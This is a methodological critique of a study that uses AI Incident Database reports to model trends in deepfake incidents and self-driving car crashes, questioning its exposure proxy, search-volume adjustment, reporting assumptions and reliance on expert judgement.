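Deepfakes have no official record to check against, so Abraham and colleagues tried to adjust the media reports themselves. AIID had 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, with very few before a surge in 2023. The researchers wanted to know whether the rise was larger than better tools and more publicity would explain. They used a negative binomial model, which suits counts that vary a lot, and set the expected number of incidents in month *t*, $\mu_t$, to

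$$\log \mu_t = a + b_1 t + b_2 t^2 + b_3 S_t + \log E_t$$

$S_t$ measures Google searches for "deepfake", and $E_t$ is a proxy for exposure. Because $\log E_t$ has a fixed coefficient of 1, doubling exposure doubles the expected count.

The exposure figure comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and give stars to projects they like. The researchers added up the stars for eight deepfake and voice-cloning tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They then looked for abrupt changes in the gap between actual and expected incidents.

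They found a shift in March 2022, after which the gap stayed higher on average for the remaining 43 months. They concluded that deepfakes had become a lasting problem a year before the raw counts surged. The shift still appeared when they changed the model's settings, although its date moved as early as September 2021. But even a result that holds under every such change could still be wrong if the reports don't track harm.

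Their explanation for the date is doubtful. They link the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but in their own list of tools they credit Roop with setting off a viral explosion in 2023. The model also includes a curve for time, so a smooth acceleration in real harm becomes part of the expected count and largely disappears from the gap.

GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure because they reflect which tools programmers like rather than how many fake videos people make. Between February and September 2025, AIID averaged 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any period. Yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the exposure figure had grown so much. One version of the analysis labels those months "rare and mitigated".

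Adjusting for searches causes a different problem, because incidents also cause searches. In January 2024, for example, fake images of Taylor Swift prompted a worldwide spike in attention. In the fitted model, a rise in searches of one standard deviation, or about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale, goes with 1.88 times as many incidents. Suppose searches rise by that much while reports double from 10 to 20 and exposure stays the same. The adjusted rise is 20/18.8, or about 6%, whichever of these explanations is true:

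| What happened | True incidents | Reporting probability | Reports | Adjusted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity made people report more | 100 → 106 | 10% → 18.8% | 10 → 20 | 6% |
| Harm doubled, which made people search more | 100 → 200 | 10% → 10% | 10 → 20 | 6% |

The adjustment is right in the first row, but in the second it removes nearly all of a real doubling.

The 1.88 figure is also very uncertain. Its 95% range is about 0.85 to 4.2, so the same 20 reports could represent an adjusted rise to more than double or a fall of about half.

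Publicity unrelated to new incidents would help separate the two explanations. If searches and reports rise after a film about deepfakes, but platforms find no more deepfakes than before in random samples of posts, the extra reports probably come from publicity. Using the previous month's searches is a weaker fix because, although this month's incidents can't have caused those searches, the previous month's incidents did if harm is growing steadily.

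The researchers also looked for the effects of 22 laws, policies and other events. They found that risk fell significantly after TikTok updated its policies in August 2020, and took this as evidence that platforms' rules can work. But AIID averaged only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around that time. The three months before the update and the three months after would each typically contain less than one incident, which is far too few to show that the update reduced risk.

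### Does reporting stay the same?

Trend comparisons assume a steady reporting probability. The evidence suggests that it changes, but nobody has measured by how much.

Trout and colleagues only suspected that growing familiarity with AI was reducing coverage, but their data allow a rough check. Relevant incidents in AIID roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while lawsuits over generative AI tripled. If lawsuits were a constant share of incidents, AIID's coverage fell by more than a quarter. But lawyers may also have become more eager to sue AI companies, which would produce the same pattern.

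An incident can also be more newsworthy because similar ones came before it. Richards and colleagues found that when Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system kept hitting parked emergency vehicles, journalists made the repetition part of the story and blamed Tesla rather than the driver. The third crash of the same kind could therefore get more coverage than the first.

The number of reports per incident also depends partly on the habits of individual contributors. Richards and colleagues report that one of AIID's most prolific contributors said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of public attention to an incident.

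New legal reporting requirements cause more sudden changes. Since 28 April 2026, California has required collision reports for driverless cars under any type of permit. It has also dropped its reports on "disengagements", when the self-driving system switched off because of a failure or safety concern. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies now file monthly and quarterly reports on stalled vehicles, hard braking, system failures and miles driven. A chart of stalled robotaxis based on DMV data would jump from zero to a steady count, even if the cars stalled no more often than before. In 2026, developers' searches of old logs had a similar effect, adding incidents that no journalist could have found.

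An analyst can start a new series on the date the rules change, but gradual changes in journalists' interests are harder to correct for because they have no start date.

### Should experts decide?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should make decisions about phases, informed by statistical models. There is a good case for this, because anyone who followed the industry in late 2023 knew that Cruise had stopped driving and wouldn't have mistaken coverage of one terrible crash for a rise in collisions. An expert would also know to exclude a navigation app.

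The demonstration uses self-driving cars. It excludes Teslas, restricts the data to California and assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. It then uses the AIID entries to identify three turning points. A collision between a Waymo car and a bus in February 2016 marks the arrival of the risk in California, a Cruise crash in June 2022 marks a rapid expansion, and an October 2023 incident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian marks Cruise's exit.

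This illustrates how experts might reason, but doesn't test whether they would be right. The researchers did the reasoning themselves, without an independent panel, in a paper that had already compared AIID with the DMV's record. They therefore could not show what someone without that record would have concluded.

Their dates also match the official record poorly. The collision reports that Alam and colleagues analysed begin in October 2014, 16 months before the risk supposedly arrived. The 2022 and 2023 turning points, which the researchers say pick out two of the most important changes in the data, fall six months and two months from the nearest abrupt change in the DMV series, an average of four months. A month chosen at random from the period would be only slightly further away, between four and five months on average.

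The assumption that cars rarely become more dangerous per mile is a bigger problem, because a regulator most needs to know when they do. Experts who assume this will tend to attribute any rise in crashes to extra driving. The California State Assembly describes a string of disruptive incidents in August 2023, days after Cruise got approval to expand its service. It also describes a federal investigation into hard braking by Cruise's cars, which ended with a software recall. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment rather than in the underlying risk.

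The researchers labelled 17 events, including fatal crashes and new regulations, by whether each should raise or lower the risk. AIID's series moved in the expected direction after six of them, in the opposite direction after eight, and hardly at all after three. None of the changes was statistically significant. The researchers attribute the fall after a fatal Uber crash in 2018 to Uber stopping its testing almost immediately. That is plausible, but if experts can explain either a rise or a fall afterwards, their explanations don't show that they could have predicted the change.

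Experts' statements can also affect the data. Abraham and colleagues describe how Atherton called deepfake fraud a default business model in an AIID blog post, and how the Guardian reported the claim four days later as a study's finding. Such coverage may prompt people to report more deepfakes, and the extra reports could then seem to confirm the expert's claim.

A real test would have experts write down their answers before they see the official figures. California's new reports on stalled robotaxis would suit such a test. Several panels, working separately, could use only news stories and AIID to estimate how many cars stalled each month and whether the rate per mile was rising. Researchers could then check whether the panels came closer to the DMV's data than a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing had changed since the previous quarter. If they did, there would be more reason to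 trust experts' estimates about deepfakes, which can't be checked against an official record.
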